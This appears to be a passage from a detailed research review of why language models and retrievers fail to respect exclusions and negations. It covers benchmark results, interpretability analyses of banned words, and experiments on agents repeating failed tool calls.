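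Much of the weaker models' difficulty was in applying the rules rather than reading them. In a separate experiment with 44 puzzles, Bao and colleagues asked the models only to translate the sentences into a formal program, and software then drew the conclusion. This raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Coder 32B from 59% to 95% and that of Llama 3 8B from 49% to 74%. A model that missed the negations would have translated the sentences incorrectly, and the software would have reached wrong conclusions.

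Claude Sonnet 5 made no mistakes with negation in these puzzles, so it must be able to process "not". Yet it repeated the excluded answer in 40% of cases when Yoon and colleagues tested it. The puzzles made negation the whole point of the task, explained what it meant and gave the model little familiar knowledge to fall back on. In "What is not the capital of Spain?", by contrast, the model has to let one short word override a well-known fact. The puzzles were also synthetic and all the same size, so a perfect score on them does not guarantee success with long or tangled rules.

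These 2026 studies of negation use only "not" or close variants of it, so they cannot show whether models lapse at different rates with "not", "without" and "except". "Without" and "besides" appear mainly in research on search.

### Searches that return what the user ruled out

When an assistant searches the web or a company's files, errors can occur before the language model writes anything. A program called a retriever chooses which pages to place in the model's context. Many retrievers use an embedding model, which converts each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The retriever then ranks pages by how closely their lists match the query's.

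The query "hotels without a pool" is about hotels and pools, so its numbers are close to those of pages about hotel pools. The table gives invented similarity scores, from 0 to 1, for three pages.

| Page | Similarity to "hotels without a pool" | Similarity to "pool" | Score after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel with a rooftop pool | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.635 |
| Hotel that mentions it has no pool | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
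| Garden inn, pools not mentioned | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.71 |

Without a penalty, the hotel with the rooftop pool ranks first. If the assistant reads only the top two pages, it misses the garden inn, which may be what the user wants.

The last column applies a method from Kim, Myung and Han (2026), in *E-SENS*. A language model first extracts the excluded part of the query, here "pool". The retriever then computes each page's similarity to this part as well, and subtracts a fraction of it:

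score = similarity to the whole query − *β* × similarity to the excluded part

With *β* = 0.3, the first hotel's score becomes 0.92 − 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.635, and it drops to last place. The garden inn moves to the top.

### How often retrievers ignore an exclusion

NevIR, a test by Weller and colleagues, uses pairs of documents that differ only in a negation, as in "The box is locked" and "The box is unlocked". Each document is the better answer to one of two queries, and a retriever passes only if it ranks the right document first for both. Random ranking would pass 25% of the time, but a retriever that ignores the negation would never pass, because it ranks the same document first for both queries. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the systems Weller and colleagues tested performed at or below the random level.

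Van den Elsen and colleagues also tested newer systems. The best were language models, such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, that received the query with a list of documents and ranked them. They improved on earlier approaches by about 20% but still performed worse than humans. These models read the query and documents together, so they can take account of how a "not" in one relates to the other, whereas an embedding model has to convert each document into numbers separately from the query.

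NevIR mainly tests negation inside documents. *ExcluIR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests exclusions in the query, which are closer to what a user of an assistant would write. One example query is for science-fiction films that came out in 2019 "besides Avengers: Endgame". The researchers gave ChatGPT pairs of related documents and had it write queries that one document answers and that explicitly reject information from the other. Human workers corrected the queries, leaving 3,452. Nine retrieval methods ranked the wanted document above the excluded one between 51% and 68% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Ordinary keyword search did so 53% of the time, since a document containing the excluded name matches more words of the query.

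Van den Elsen and colleagues found that training a system on either NevIR or ExcluIR did not reliably improve its results on the other. Only systems that read the query and the documents together did reasonably well on both.

More recent embedding models still have the problem. Kim and colleagues tested two from OpenAI and two from the Qwen3 family on the ExcluIR queries, searching a collection of 90,406 documents. The wanted document was among the top five results for about 94% of queries, but the excluded one was also among them for 73% to 89%. An assistant that reads the top five results would therefore usually receive both documents.

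With *β* = 0.3, the excluded document appeared in the top five for only 39% to 54% of queries, and the wanted document stayed there for 93% to 94%. A stronger penalty also removes good results. At *β* = 1, excluded documents fell to about 3%, but the wanted document was found for only 78% to 84% of queries, averaged over lists of three to nine results. Some of the lost documents mentioned the excluded thing only in passing. In the hotel example, the page that says "no pool" answers the query most directly, but a large *β* would push it far below the garden inn because it contains the word "pool".

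The penalty works only if the language model correctly identifies what the user wants to exclude. Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. One of their queries was for the location of Friday Harbor Airport "without bringing up Dayton International Airport", where the model has to identify Dayton as the unwanted part. The large drop in excluded documents, with almost no loss of wanted ones, suggests that the model usually interpreted such phrases correctly. The exclusion was lost in the comparison of embeddings, not because a language model can't understand "without".

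The ExcluIR figures probably overstate how often this happens in everyday searches, because the researchers deliberately chose pairs of closely related documents. They also measure what reaches the context, not what the assistant writes. A good model can read a page about a hotel with a pool and leave that hotel out of its recommendations, but it cannot recommend the garden inn if the retriever never supplied the inn's page. The pages it does receive may also keep mentioning the excluded option, which could prime the model to bring it up.

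### Lapses that misreading cannot explain

Misreading is a more plausible cause when the model is small, has to answer at once or faces an unusual sentence. It does not fit well with the results for ordinary bans. The models Vasileva tested nearly always avoided a banned word but often used a banned letter, whereas a model that misread the ban should have failed at both. In the edit-catalog experiment, an explicit "do not" made repeats rarer. If the models had misread the instruction, repeats should have stayed the same or increased.

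Misreading also cannot explain why a model sometimes restates an exclusion correctly and still breaks it. A model that restates the exclusion must have had it in the context and processed the negation correctly, so the lapse must come from whatever made the excluded option more likely than the alternatives when the model wrote its answer.

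## How the model's usual answer competes with the exclusion

A model that reads an exclusion correctly still has to make the excluded option less likely than the alternatives. The more likely the option was to begin with, the harder this is. Lowering a word's probability from 0.9 to 0.1 means reducing its log-odds by about 4.4, but lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 means reducing them by only about 0.8. An instruction that reduced the log-odds of every excluded word by 2 would be more than enough in the second case, but in the first it would leave the word with a probability of about 0.55.

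Both stages of training can produce high starting probabilities. Pretraining makes "Paris" almost certain after "The capital of France is", and later training adds habits such as using bulleted lists and commenting code.

### Semantic pressure and the lapse rate

For *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana wrote 2,500 prompts that each have one expected word as the answer. They include idioms ("Spill the ..."), facts, everyday knowledge, short creative sentences and deliberately strange ones. Rana gave each prompt to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with an instruction to answer in one word, both with and without a ban such as "Do not use the word 'beans' in your answer." With the ban, Rana sampled 16 answers per prompt, 40,000 in total.

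Semantic pressure (*P0*), the word's probability without the ban, covers every form the word can take, such as "Paris", "paris" or "Paris.", and a form may consist of several tokens. The probability of a form is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. *P0* is the sum over all the forms:

*P0* = Σ (over forms *s*) Π (over tokens *i*) *P*(*s*ᵢ | prompt, earlier tokens of *s*)

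The revised version of the paper relates *P0* to the probability of a lapse, *p*, with this curve:

*p* = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 × *P0*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

The lapse rate rose from 5% at the lowest pressure to 44% at the highest. The table compares the change in log-odds needed to bring a word down to 10% with the change the curve implies.

| Probability without the ban | Reduction needed to reach 10% | Lapse rate on the curve | Reduction implied by the curve |
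|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 5% | None (a rise of 1.7) |
| 20% | 0.8 | 8% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.2 | 17% | 1.6 |
| 90% | 4.4 | 39% | 2.7 |
| 99% | 6.8 | 45% | 4.8 |

By this measure, the ban affects words with strong pressure more than words with weak pressure. Lapses are still more common at high pressure because the reduction needed grows faster than the reduction achieved. These figures are rough because the curve averages over many prompts, and individual prompts can behave very differently.

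The first row suggests that banning a very unlikely word can make it more likely, which would be a case of priming. But a curve of this form with these values cannot go below 5%, so the apparent rise may come from the choice of curve. A firmer test would take the unlikely words and compare their probabilities with and without the ban, prompt by prompt.

### Figures from the first version

Rana corrected the curve after publishing the first version, whose figures still circulate. That version gave *p* = σ(−2.40 + 2.27 × *P0*), with lapses rising from 9% to 46%. The corrected curve starts lower and rises more steeply, but the correction does not change the main result.

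The first version also called the relationship remarkably tight and reported that pressure explained 78% of the variance in lapse rates. But the averages and error margins in the same version imply that grouping individual prompts by pressure accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between them. Many prompts with strong pressure produced almost no lapses, and many others produced them nearly every time.

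The lapse rate also rose less smoothly than the fitted curve. In the first version's data, it stayed between 20% and 21% as pressure went from 0.2 to 0.8, while the curve rose from about 13% to 36%. About 84% of the prompts had pressures outside this range, so the curve depended mainly on the difference between very weak and very strong pressure.

The curve also doesn't establish that pressure causes the lapses, because Rana didn't vary the pressure on a given word while keeping everything else the same. Prompts with high pressure may also be the ones with no acceptable alternative, which would make their bans harder to keep for a different reason. However, Yoon and colleagues found that six open models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident of it, which suggests that the pattern isn't limited to Qwen.

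### What happens in the last layers

Rana used a technique called the logit lens to find where the excluded word gains its probability. It converts the model's running total into token probabilities after every layer, as if the model had to answer at that point. In the first version's results, the expected word's probability stayed below 0.01% through roughly the first 20 of the 28 layers, with or without the ban, and then rose steeply.

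Rana next separated the contributions of attention and the feed-forward part in each layer. In the last layer, attention lowered the probability of the excluded word by 5 percentage points when the model followed the ban and by 13 points when it broke the ban. The feed-forward part raised the probability by 10 points when the model followed the ban and by 39 points when it did not. Attention therefore lowered the word's probability more in the failures, but the feed-forward part more than cancelled this effect.

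Attention may carry the instruction forward while the feed-forward part supplies the association learned in training, such as the one between France and Paris. The fourfold difference in the feed-forward contribution is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because Rana measured it in probability. The same increase in log-odds changes the probability more when the word starts near 50%. An increase of one unit raises a word from 50% to 73%, but from 5% to only about 13%. Since the excluded word was generally more likely in the failures, its higher starting probability could account for some of the difference.

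Attention and the feed-forward part may also play different roles in other models. In the two models that Zhou and colleagues traced, attention worked against the negation in some later layers, though their prompts did not ban a particular word. The two studies' findings therefore differ on whether the feed-forward part is the main source of the push towards the excluded word.

Activation patching tests more directly whether a layer affects the answer. A researcher runs the same question with and without the ban and saves the running total at each layer. The researcher then repeats the run with the ban, but replaces the running total at one layer with the one from the run without the ban. If the probability of the excluded word changes, the difference between the two running totals at that layer affects the answer.

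Rana applied this method to 769 prompts with a pressure of at least 0.8. According to the first version, replacing the running total at one of the last four layers raised the probability of the excluded word by 3 to 7 points. The same replacement lowered the probability at most of the earlier layers, sometimes by about 20 points.

Almost any explanation would lead us to expect the rise in the last layers, since replacing the running total just before the output nearly removes the ban. The method also replaces everything the model has computed at that point, so it can't show that the feed-forward part specifically caused the lapse. The drop at earlier layers is harder to explain, because a running total from a run without a ban should favour the word. Rana suggests that this total contains information that later layers use to suppress the word.

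### Comparing failures with successes

In the first version, Rana reports that when the model obeyed the ban, the instruction lowered the excluded word's probability by an average of 22.8 points, from about 30% to 8%. When the model broke the ban, the reduction was only 5.2 points, from about 71% to 66%. Rana concluded that the instruction had a systematically weaker effect when the model failed to obey it.

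Part of this gap comes from how the comparison defines a failure. A case counts as a failure if the word appears in the output, which happens more often when its probability has stayed high. Suppose two words each have a probability of 90%, and a ban reduces one to 70% and the other to 10%. If the model answers each prompt 100 times, the first word causes about 70 failures and the second about 10. The average reduction is then 27.5 points among the failures and 65 among the successes. The gap in this example comes entirely from sorting the answers by outcome, and doesn't explain why the ban worked better on one word than on the other.

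A ban still suppresses some words more than others, and the layer measurements describe how the two groups differ. But to find out why they differ, a researcher would have to compare prompts by something measured before the model answers, such as pressure or the kind of question.

The first version's best-known claim is that 87.5% of failures (441 of 504) came from priming. Rana counted a failure as priming if the banned word in the instruction received more attention than "do not", or if the ban had raised the word's probability. Rana attributed the other 63 failures to the feed-forward part of the model overriding a ban that had begun to work.

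The attention figures do not support this division. Among prompts with pressure above 0.8, the banned word received an attention score of 0.205 in failures and 0.200 in successes. For "do not", the scores were 0.141 and 0.142. On average, the successes also showed more attention to the word than to the negation, so they would tend to meet the same condition, and it cannot identify the cause of the failures.

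A model also has to attend to the banned word to suppress it, so high attention to that word may mean that the model is following the instruction. The first version recommended bans that avoid naming the word but did not test any, so its 87.5% figure does not estimate how many lapses such wording would prevent.

One of its examples of an override is also arithmetically impossible. For a prompt about Brazil's currency, it reports that the ban reduced the probability of "real" by 92 percentage points and left it at 82%, so the original probability would have been 174%.

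### When another answer is available

Rana's task makes bans unusually hard to keep because the banned word is often the only correct answer. A model asked for the capital of France in one word without "Paris" has to give a wrong answer, decline or break the ban. But a model planning an evening for a traveller who dislikes jazz can suggest a museum or a restaurant. The 44% lapse rate at the highest pressure is therefore a poor estimate of how often models lapse when a request leaves good alternatives.

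In the game Taboo, a model has more room to rephrase, although the forbidden words are likely choices for describing the target. When Candussio and colleagues gave Gemma 3 4B the list of forbidden words, the share of descriptions that obeyed the rules rose from 34.0% to 91.2%, an increase of about 3 in the log-odds that a whole description complies. For gpt-oss-20b without reasoning, the share rose from 24.7% to 72.2%, an increase of about 2.

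With reasoning on, gpt-oss-20b obeyed the rules in 97.4% of its descriptions. In the rest, it used words that shared a root with a forbidden word, but never the exact forbidden word. Reasoning lets a model plan a description around the forbidden words before writing it, which it can't do when giving a one-word answer without reasoning. These results cover two small models and descriptions of up to 30 words.

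### Instructions that go against fine-tuning habits

The defaults in these word tests are specific words, but a default can also be a way of presenting an answer, which is harder to express as a single *P0*. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses instructions that oppose the conventions people follow when they write example replies for fine-tuning. Such replies are usually correct and neatly formatted, with comments in the code, so the test instructions ask for features such as deliberate spelling mistakes, wrong answers or code without comments.

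It contains 1,012 questions of eight types, half in English and half in Chinese. Language models scored the answers. The researchers chose a judge model for each type and raised its agreement with human experts to 98%. Two of the types consist largely of exclusions. One forbids comments in code, and the other forbids the usual formatting. For example, one question asks for ten pieces of advice on building a good physique without separate paragraphs, numbers or bullet points. The table gives some of the models' scores out of 100 on the English questions.

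| Model | Code without comments | Unusual formatting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 83.7 | 72.7 |
| o3, high reasoning | 82.9 | 68.4 |
| Claude 4 Opus, reasoning | 80.1 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 79.7 | 57.9 |
| Qwen3-235B, no reasoning | 85.4 | 21.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.1 | 29.3 |

All of these models did better at leaving out comments than at giving up their usual formatting, probably because comments are separate from the working code, so a model can omit them and write the rest as usual. But writing ten pieces of advice in one unbroken paragraph requires a different structure from the start. Claude 4 Opus failed a request to describe a week's travel planning without "a list or segmented form". It dropped the list but wrote ordinary paragraphs, which are the next most usual way to divide a text.

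In English, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored much higher on formatting, but the version without reasoning scored slightly higher on comments. In Chinese, the reasoning version scored higher on both. Zhang and colleagues also tested Doubao-Seed-1.6 with reasoning on and off, and its overall scores were higher with reasoning in both languages. They suggest that a model can use reasoning to draft an answer, detect that it has followed its habit, and correct the draft.

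The models were usually capable of the unusual answers. When the researchers drew 32 answers per question and kept the best, four of five models scored about 90 or higher. Success on any single attempt could still be rare. If attempts are independent, a 7% chance of success on each gives at least one good answer in 32 attempts about 90% of the time. The result shows that the excluded habit is a strong preference that a model can sometimes depart from, as the idea of a default predicts.

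*Inverse IFEval* provides weaker evidence about where the habits come from. The researchers identified the habits from their own experience with fine-tuning data and did not test the same models before fine-tuning. Low scores can also have other causes. For example, one question asks for code without comments but also requires every variable name to be a letter followed by a number, so a model could fail it without writing any comments. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

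### The same default in models that obey differently

In *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026), the excluded option is the em dash, the long dash that many readers associate with AI writing. Four models wrote essays of about 1,000 words on ten everyday topics, first freely, then with a ban on lists and other formatting, and finally with the added sentence "Do not use em dashes."

| Model | Em dashes per 1,000 words, free | Formatting banned | Em dashes also banned |
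|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.7 | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.5 | 8.2 | 3.9 |

DeepSeek V3 and Claude Opus 4.6 used em dashes about equally often when free to do so, but only DeepSeek kept using them after the explicit ban. How often a model uses an option by default is therefore not enough to predict how well it will obey an exclusion, because models also differ in how strongly they respond to the instruction. With only ten essays per condition, the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap between these two models is large.

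In a larger comparison of 12 models, 11 stopped using headings, bullet points, bold type and numbered lists completely when told not to use formatting. Models scored poorly on formatting in *Inverse IFEval*, but Freeburg's instruction was easier to follow. It asked for "flowing prose paragraphs", which told the models what to write instead, while *Inverse IFEval* often excluded paragraphs as well.

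### Software rules that oppose the usual solution

*Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* tested whether models follow technical rules less often when the rules conflict with how they usually program. In the main experiment, combinations of models designed, wrote and checked programs for 12 tasks, each with six rules. The study labelled two of the rules in each task "counter-intuitive" in advance because they excluded the approach a model would probably take. The other four were ordinary, such as a requirement to use a particular programming language.

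Across 247 completed runs, the programs satisfied 99.8% of the ordinary rules and 90.5% of the counter-intuitive ones. An automatic scorer first reported 73 violations, but checking its results reduced the number to 47. Of these, 46 involved counter-intuitive rules.

Violation rates varied widely around the average, and two rules about styling web pages accounted for 36 of the 47 violations. One required the program to keep styles in a separate file called a CSS Module, and the models broke it in 81% of runs. The other banned styles written directly into page elements, and the models broke it in 90% of runs. The second rule is the better example of a habit prevailing over an exclusion, because the task with the first rule also required all the code to be in a single file, which conflicts with using a separate one.

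A further experiment tested Claude Opus on eight bans unrelated to styling. Opus obeyed seven of them in all nine runs, including bans on Python's standard logging tool and on a common way of inserting values into text. It broke the eighth in all nine runs, a ban on *urllib*, which is a standard Python package for working with web addresses and downloads. Opus wrote its own download code, as the rule intended, but still used *urllib* to split the address into parts.

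The *urllib* case shows that a model can replace its default in the main step of a task and then return to it in a minor one. The ban's breadth may also have contributed, since it covered the whole package when its obvious purpose was to rule out the download function. Opus obeyed the other seven bans, even though the researchers had expected them to be difficult. They never measured what the models would do without the rules, so some of those bans may have excluded options that Opus was unlikely to use. Huang and colleagues did run tasks without the rule to find the default, and they also found lower compliance with rules that opposed the default.

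The wording of the rules hardly affected compliance. Each set of rules came in full sentences, short phrases or terse tags such as "NO_TW" for a ban on the Tailwind styling library. Overall compliance differed by only 0.3 percentage points between the full sentences and the tags. If the models had broken rules mostly because they misread them, the tags should have caused more violations. The result fits better with the models understanding the rules but having a usual solution that conflicted with them.

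### Habits from pretraining and from later training

Researchers can separate the effects of pretraining and later training by comparing a base model, which has only been pretrained, with the version that received later training. Rana tested only the later version of Qwen. The association between "France" and "Paris" must largely come from pretraining, but the experiment can't show whether later training made "Paris" more likely as a one-word answer or made the ban more effective.

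Some verbal habits seem to come from training after pretraining. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compared a base Llama model with its instruction-trained version. Almost all the words that earlier studies had identified as overused by language models appeared more often in the instruction-trained version's output. The study also found that people preferred texts containing many of the words that this version used more often. Training on human preferences could therefore have made these words more common without anyone intending it.

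Later training can also weaken a habit. Freeburg compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after this training. The base model used four em dashes in 8,186 words, and the later version used none in 9,241. Headings, lists and similar formatting fell from 28 instances to 5. Four em dashes are too few to measure a rate, but the drop in formatting is clearer. Freeburg argues that later training strengthened the em dash habit in OpenAI's models, but this is a conjecture because the base versions of those models are not public.

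Two further studies measured steerability, or how well a model adapts its answers to examples or descriptions in the context. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) found that instruction-trained models were generally worse at this than their base versions, although they could still use examples to perform ordinary tasks. Possible reasons given in the paper include strong learned preferences and too much training on questions with a single right answer. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) found that steerability fell further as training pressure increased.

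These results do not imply that a base model would follow exclusions better. Steerability tests do not include instructions to leave something out, and the later training that creates some of these habits also teaches the model to follow exclusions.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces one such habit, mentioning goblins and similar creatures, to a reward that favoured these mentions in training for a "Nerdy" personality. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. When employees noticed the habit in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, the company added an exclusion to the agent's instructions. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the exclusion appeared twice and named goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

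## How naming the excluded option can bring it back

When OpenAI told Codex not to mention six creatures, the instruction put their names into the context of a model that already tended to mention goblins. In "do not mention X", naming X can prime the model to write it, while "do not" makes the model less likely to. People often claim that such instructions make X more likely, but that happens only if the priming is stronger than the prohibition. A study that measures priming alone therefore cannot show that users should stop writing bans.

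### White bears in people and in models

The idea that naming an excluded option can bring it back comes from psychology. In 1987, Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked people to say aloud whatever came to mind while trying not to think of a white bear. The bear kept coming to mind. When later asked to think of it, these people did so more often than people who had been asked to think of it from the start. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) links the effect to monitoring: people check whether they are avoiding a thought, and the check brings it back, especially when they are busy with something else.

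The analogy with language models is loose. Wegner's participants had to keep an idea out of their thoughts, but a model only has to keep it out of its text, and may need to represent the idea internally to do that. The rebound in people came after they had stopped trying to suppress the idea, whereas a ban stays in a model's context word for word until software removes it. Mental load in people is also other work that competes with the suppression, while the researchers simulate it in models by adding text.

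In Wegner's experiment, people who had tried to avoid the thought ended up having it more than people who had tried to have it. Models showed the opposite result in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). Researchers told models to write a given sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums", then measured how closely the numbers inside the model matched a stored pattern for that word. In every model tested, the match was weaker after "don't think about" than after "think about", but still above the baseline.

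### Heads that copy and heads that suppress copying

Each layer of a model has many attention units called heads, which bring forward different information from the earlier text. Some, called induction heads, continue sequences that have occurred before. If the context contains "Dixieland jazz" and "Dixieland" appears again, an induction head raises the logit of "jazz".

Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, found a broader effect that needs no such trigger. They asked five models questions such as what color mangoes are on the inside, with unrelated text in front, sometimes only a random word such as "Promotion". Words in that text, even random ones, became more likely as answers, an effect the researchers call contextual entrainment. It also occurred in the version of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had trained to follow instructions.

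Most of these words started with probabilities between 0.001% and 0.1%, and the added text could multiply those probabilities by 10 to 100. A hundredfold increase takes a word from 0.001% to only 0.1%. Naming a word can therefore make it much more likely and still leave it rare, although a long reply gives it many chances to appear.

When Niu and colleagues turned off between 3% and 10% of the attention heads, entrainment largely disappeared. They found mostly different heads for different kinds of fact, so anyone trying to reduce entrainment might have to search for the heads again for each kind, as *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) points out. But in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) identified a shared set of only 2% to 4% of the heads. Turning these off reduced entrainment without hurting performance.

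Liu and Chu measured the probability of whole sentences in 26 models. Adding a sentence to the prompt made it more likely as a reply, even if it was false. This effect was weaker in larger models, but the added sentence had more influence on their other replies, so irrelevant text still affects larger models.

Other heads work against copying. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes two in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, that lower the probability of a word other heads are about to copy. When the researchers replaced the signal from the copying heads, the suppressing heads stopped paying extra attention to the name that would have been copied, so they were responding to the copying, without any ban. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) examines whether such heads target false statements, and finds signs that one of them suppresses copying in general. A head like this could help a model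 follow a ban, but it would also lower the probability of a word the user had asked for.

### Changing the distance between the ban and the answer

Mann and colleagues created ReboundBench, a set of 5,000 prompts that each contain a topic, a ban and some filler. One prompt contains a request for a text about farm animals, the instruction "Do not mention sheep", and filler about cows and pigs. The filler is up to 1,024 tokens long and consists of text on the topic, grammatical sentences with little content, or repetition of the surrounding text. The researchers measured how likely nine open models were to produce the banned word next, without having them write full replies.

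They define rebound after filler of length *ℓ* as

rebound(*ℓ*) = log₂ *P*(banned word after filler of length *ℓ*) − average log₂ *P*(banned word after the longest fillers)

A rebound of 1 means that the banned word is twice as likely as it is after the longest fillers. Most of the models showed a clear rebound soon after the ban, and the rebound was largest when the filler was on the topic. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the two largest models, showed little or no rebound.

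This comparison does not test whether the ban backfired, because the baseline contains the same ban further from the point of measurement. Mann and colleagues argue that the ban has lost most of its effect at that distance, so the baseline gives the word's natural probability. But the effect of mentioning the word would fade too. A neutral remark about sheep might produce the same pattern, with the word most likely just after someone has used it. Mann and colleagues also wrote matching prompts without a ban and defined a score to compare the two sets, but they report no values for it.

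They conclude that longer filler intensifies the rebound, which doesn't fit their results. In every case but one, which involved GPT-OSS-20B, the rebound had fallen to half its peak within the shortest quarter of the fillers. By definition, it also averages zero at the longest fillers.

Five of the nine models, including GPT-2 Small and GPT-NeoX-20B, are base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. For these models, "Do not mention sheep" mostly signals that the text is about sheep. Later training can give the prohibition more weight, and some researchers have trained models specifically on this difficulty, which they call the Pink Elephant problem.

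The researchers also turned off the heads of Llama 3 8B Instruct one at a time. About 27% of the heads raised the banned word's probability, 30% lowered it, and the rest made little difference. Between 15 and 20 heads accounted for at least 80% of the rebound. Without the same test on a neutral mention of the word, it is unclear whether the heads that raised its probability were responding to the ban or simply copying the word.

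### Detecting a banned concept inside the model

*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) looked for banned concepts both inside the model and in its replies. The researchers combined 136 short writing tasks with different instructions about 17 groups of concepts, such as weapons, religion and white bears. Their main model was Llama 3.1 8B.

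To look inside the model, they trained probes, which are simple formulas that estimate whether a concept is present. A probe multiplies the numbers at a given layer (*h*) by learned weights (*w*), adds a constant (*b*), and converts the result to a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

The reply scores measure how similar each reply is in meaning to the concept. The table shows averages over all the concepts, with the white bear prompts as examples. The probe scores come from layer 1 and cover the whole prompt.

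| Added to "Describe an arctic environment" | Probe score | Similarity of replies | Replies naming the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.16 | 0.275 | 10.0% |
| "Include white bear in the description" | 0.76 | 0.395 | 48.3% |
| "Do not mention white bear" | 0.79 | 0.284 | 0% |
| A ban that describes the bear without naming it | 0.66 | 0.282 | 0% |
| "Do not mention flowers" | Not reported | 0.299 | 12.3% |

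The probe score is high after a ban largely because the prompt contains words related to the concept. When the probes read only the positions of those words, they already scored 0.80 at layer 0, the model's input before any layer has processed it, whether the prompt banned the concept or requested it. At that point the probes are detecting the prompt's wording, since the model has not yet done anything to suppress or retain the concept.

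The last position in the prompt is more informative because the model begins its reply from there. A ban raised the score at that position by at most 0.28, in layer 3, and the difference shrank in later layers. After a request to include the concept, the score stayed high in the middle and later layers. Information about the banned concept therefore reached that position but faded more than information about a requested one.

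The version of the ban that didn't name the polar bear prohibited the model from mentioning or alluding to "a large white mammal living in arctic regions". The probes still detected the bear, so they were not just recognizing its name. But anyone reading that description would also think of a polar bear, so the concept was still in the prompt. This control therefore cannot show that the concept persists for any reason other than because the prompt described it.

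Compared with no instruction, banning a concept made replies slightly more similar to it, by 0.012 on average, or 0.23 standard deviations of the differences between matched replies. Asking for the concept raised similarity by 0.120. Banning something unrelated also raised similarity to the concept, by 0.024. A shift of the size found after a direct ban can therefore occur without any mention of the concept, so the experiment does not show that naming it was responsible.

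The zeros in the last column may also be an artifact, because Ramnauth and Scassellati removed replies that named the concept from their analyses of bans on that concept. For the direct ban, 375 of the 408 replies remain. If all 33 missing replies named the concept, the lapse rate was 8%, close to the 10% for no instruction. The removal also lowers the average similarity after a direct ban but not after an unrelated one, so the lower average does not prove that naming a concept in a ban pushes replies away from it.

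Some replies avoided the banned words but stayed close to the topic. When told not to mention self-harm, models often wrote about crisis management, safety planning and psychiatric care. Such replies would satisfy a ban on the phrase, but a user who wanted to avoid the subject would consider them a failure. A model could also arrive at these topics simply because they suit the writing task.

### Options the assistant has already tried

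The assistant can also introduce the option that the user later excludes. If a chatbot proposes a jazz club and the user says no, the proposal stays in the conversation, where the model can copy it. Similarly, when a software agent's command fails, the surrounding software usually records the command and the error message in the context, then prompts the model to continue.

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested whether this record makes the model less likely to try the same thing again. Let *C* be the context before the attempt and *a* the action that fails. The "corrective gain" is

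*G* = ln *P*(*a* | *C*) − ln *P*(*a* | *C*, *a*, error)

A positive *G* means that the record made the failed action less likely, as the software's designers intend. To separate the effect of the action's text from that of the error message, Gumaan also replaced the message with a neutral one, such as "Call recorded":

copying = ln *P*(*a* | *C*, *a*, neutral) − ln *P*(*a* | *C*)

meaning = ln *P*(*a* | *C*, *a*, error) − ln *P*(*a* | *C*, *a*, neutral)

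The neutral term cancels when the two are added, so copying + meaning = −*G*.

The main experiment used a simulated office with 12 tools for tasks such as finding a contact or writing a file. Gumaan made correct calls fail by introducing typical mistakes, such as a missing argument, and gave the same failures to six models. *G* was negative in all six. In the largest, SmolLM2-1.7B, copying contributed 11.67 and meaning 2.24, for a total of 13.91. Across the six, copying accounted for 83% of the effect. In this environment, the error message made the call slightly more likely when it should have made it less likely, possibly because the message named the tool and the argument again.

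Each token of the failed call became about 2.8 times as likely on average. That would be a modest increase for a single banned word, but the increases multiply across the many tokens of a tool call, so copying favours long exact strings much more than isolated words.

Gumaan then compared the failed call with the correct one and two other wrong ones. Among these four, the failed call's share of the probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54 after the failure. It rose from 0.01 to 0.25 in Llama 3.2 1B and from 0.14 to 0.88 in the smallest model, with 135 million parameters. When the models always chose the most likely token, they reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of cases, up from none before the failure. Two of the six models never reproduced it, although it had become more likely in them too.

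Further tests also suggested that the text of the call was the main cause. Rewriting the error message, even to include the argument the model should have used, made no clear difference. Quoting the call a second time in the message made the model more likely to repeat it, and so did recording more failures of the same call. Replacing the call with a short description of the error removed 76% of the effect, and a bare note that an attempt had failed worked at least as well.

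In a second environment, three of the models had to repair short Python programs. The effect per token was about the same, but here the error messages made the failed program slightly less likely. The models responded to what the messages meant, but their tendency to copy was much stronger.

### When "do not repeat" fails and when it works

Gumaan also instructed two models not to repeat a call that had already failed, but the instruction had no clear effect. The log probability of a repeat changed by +0.07 on average (95% interval −0.07 to +0.21). Gumaan attributes the lack of a clear effect to how hard it is to forbid a string that is already in the context.

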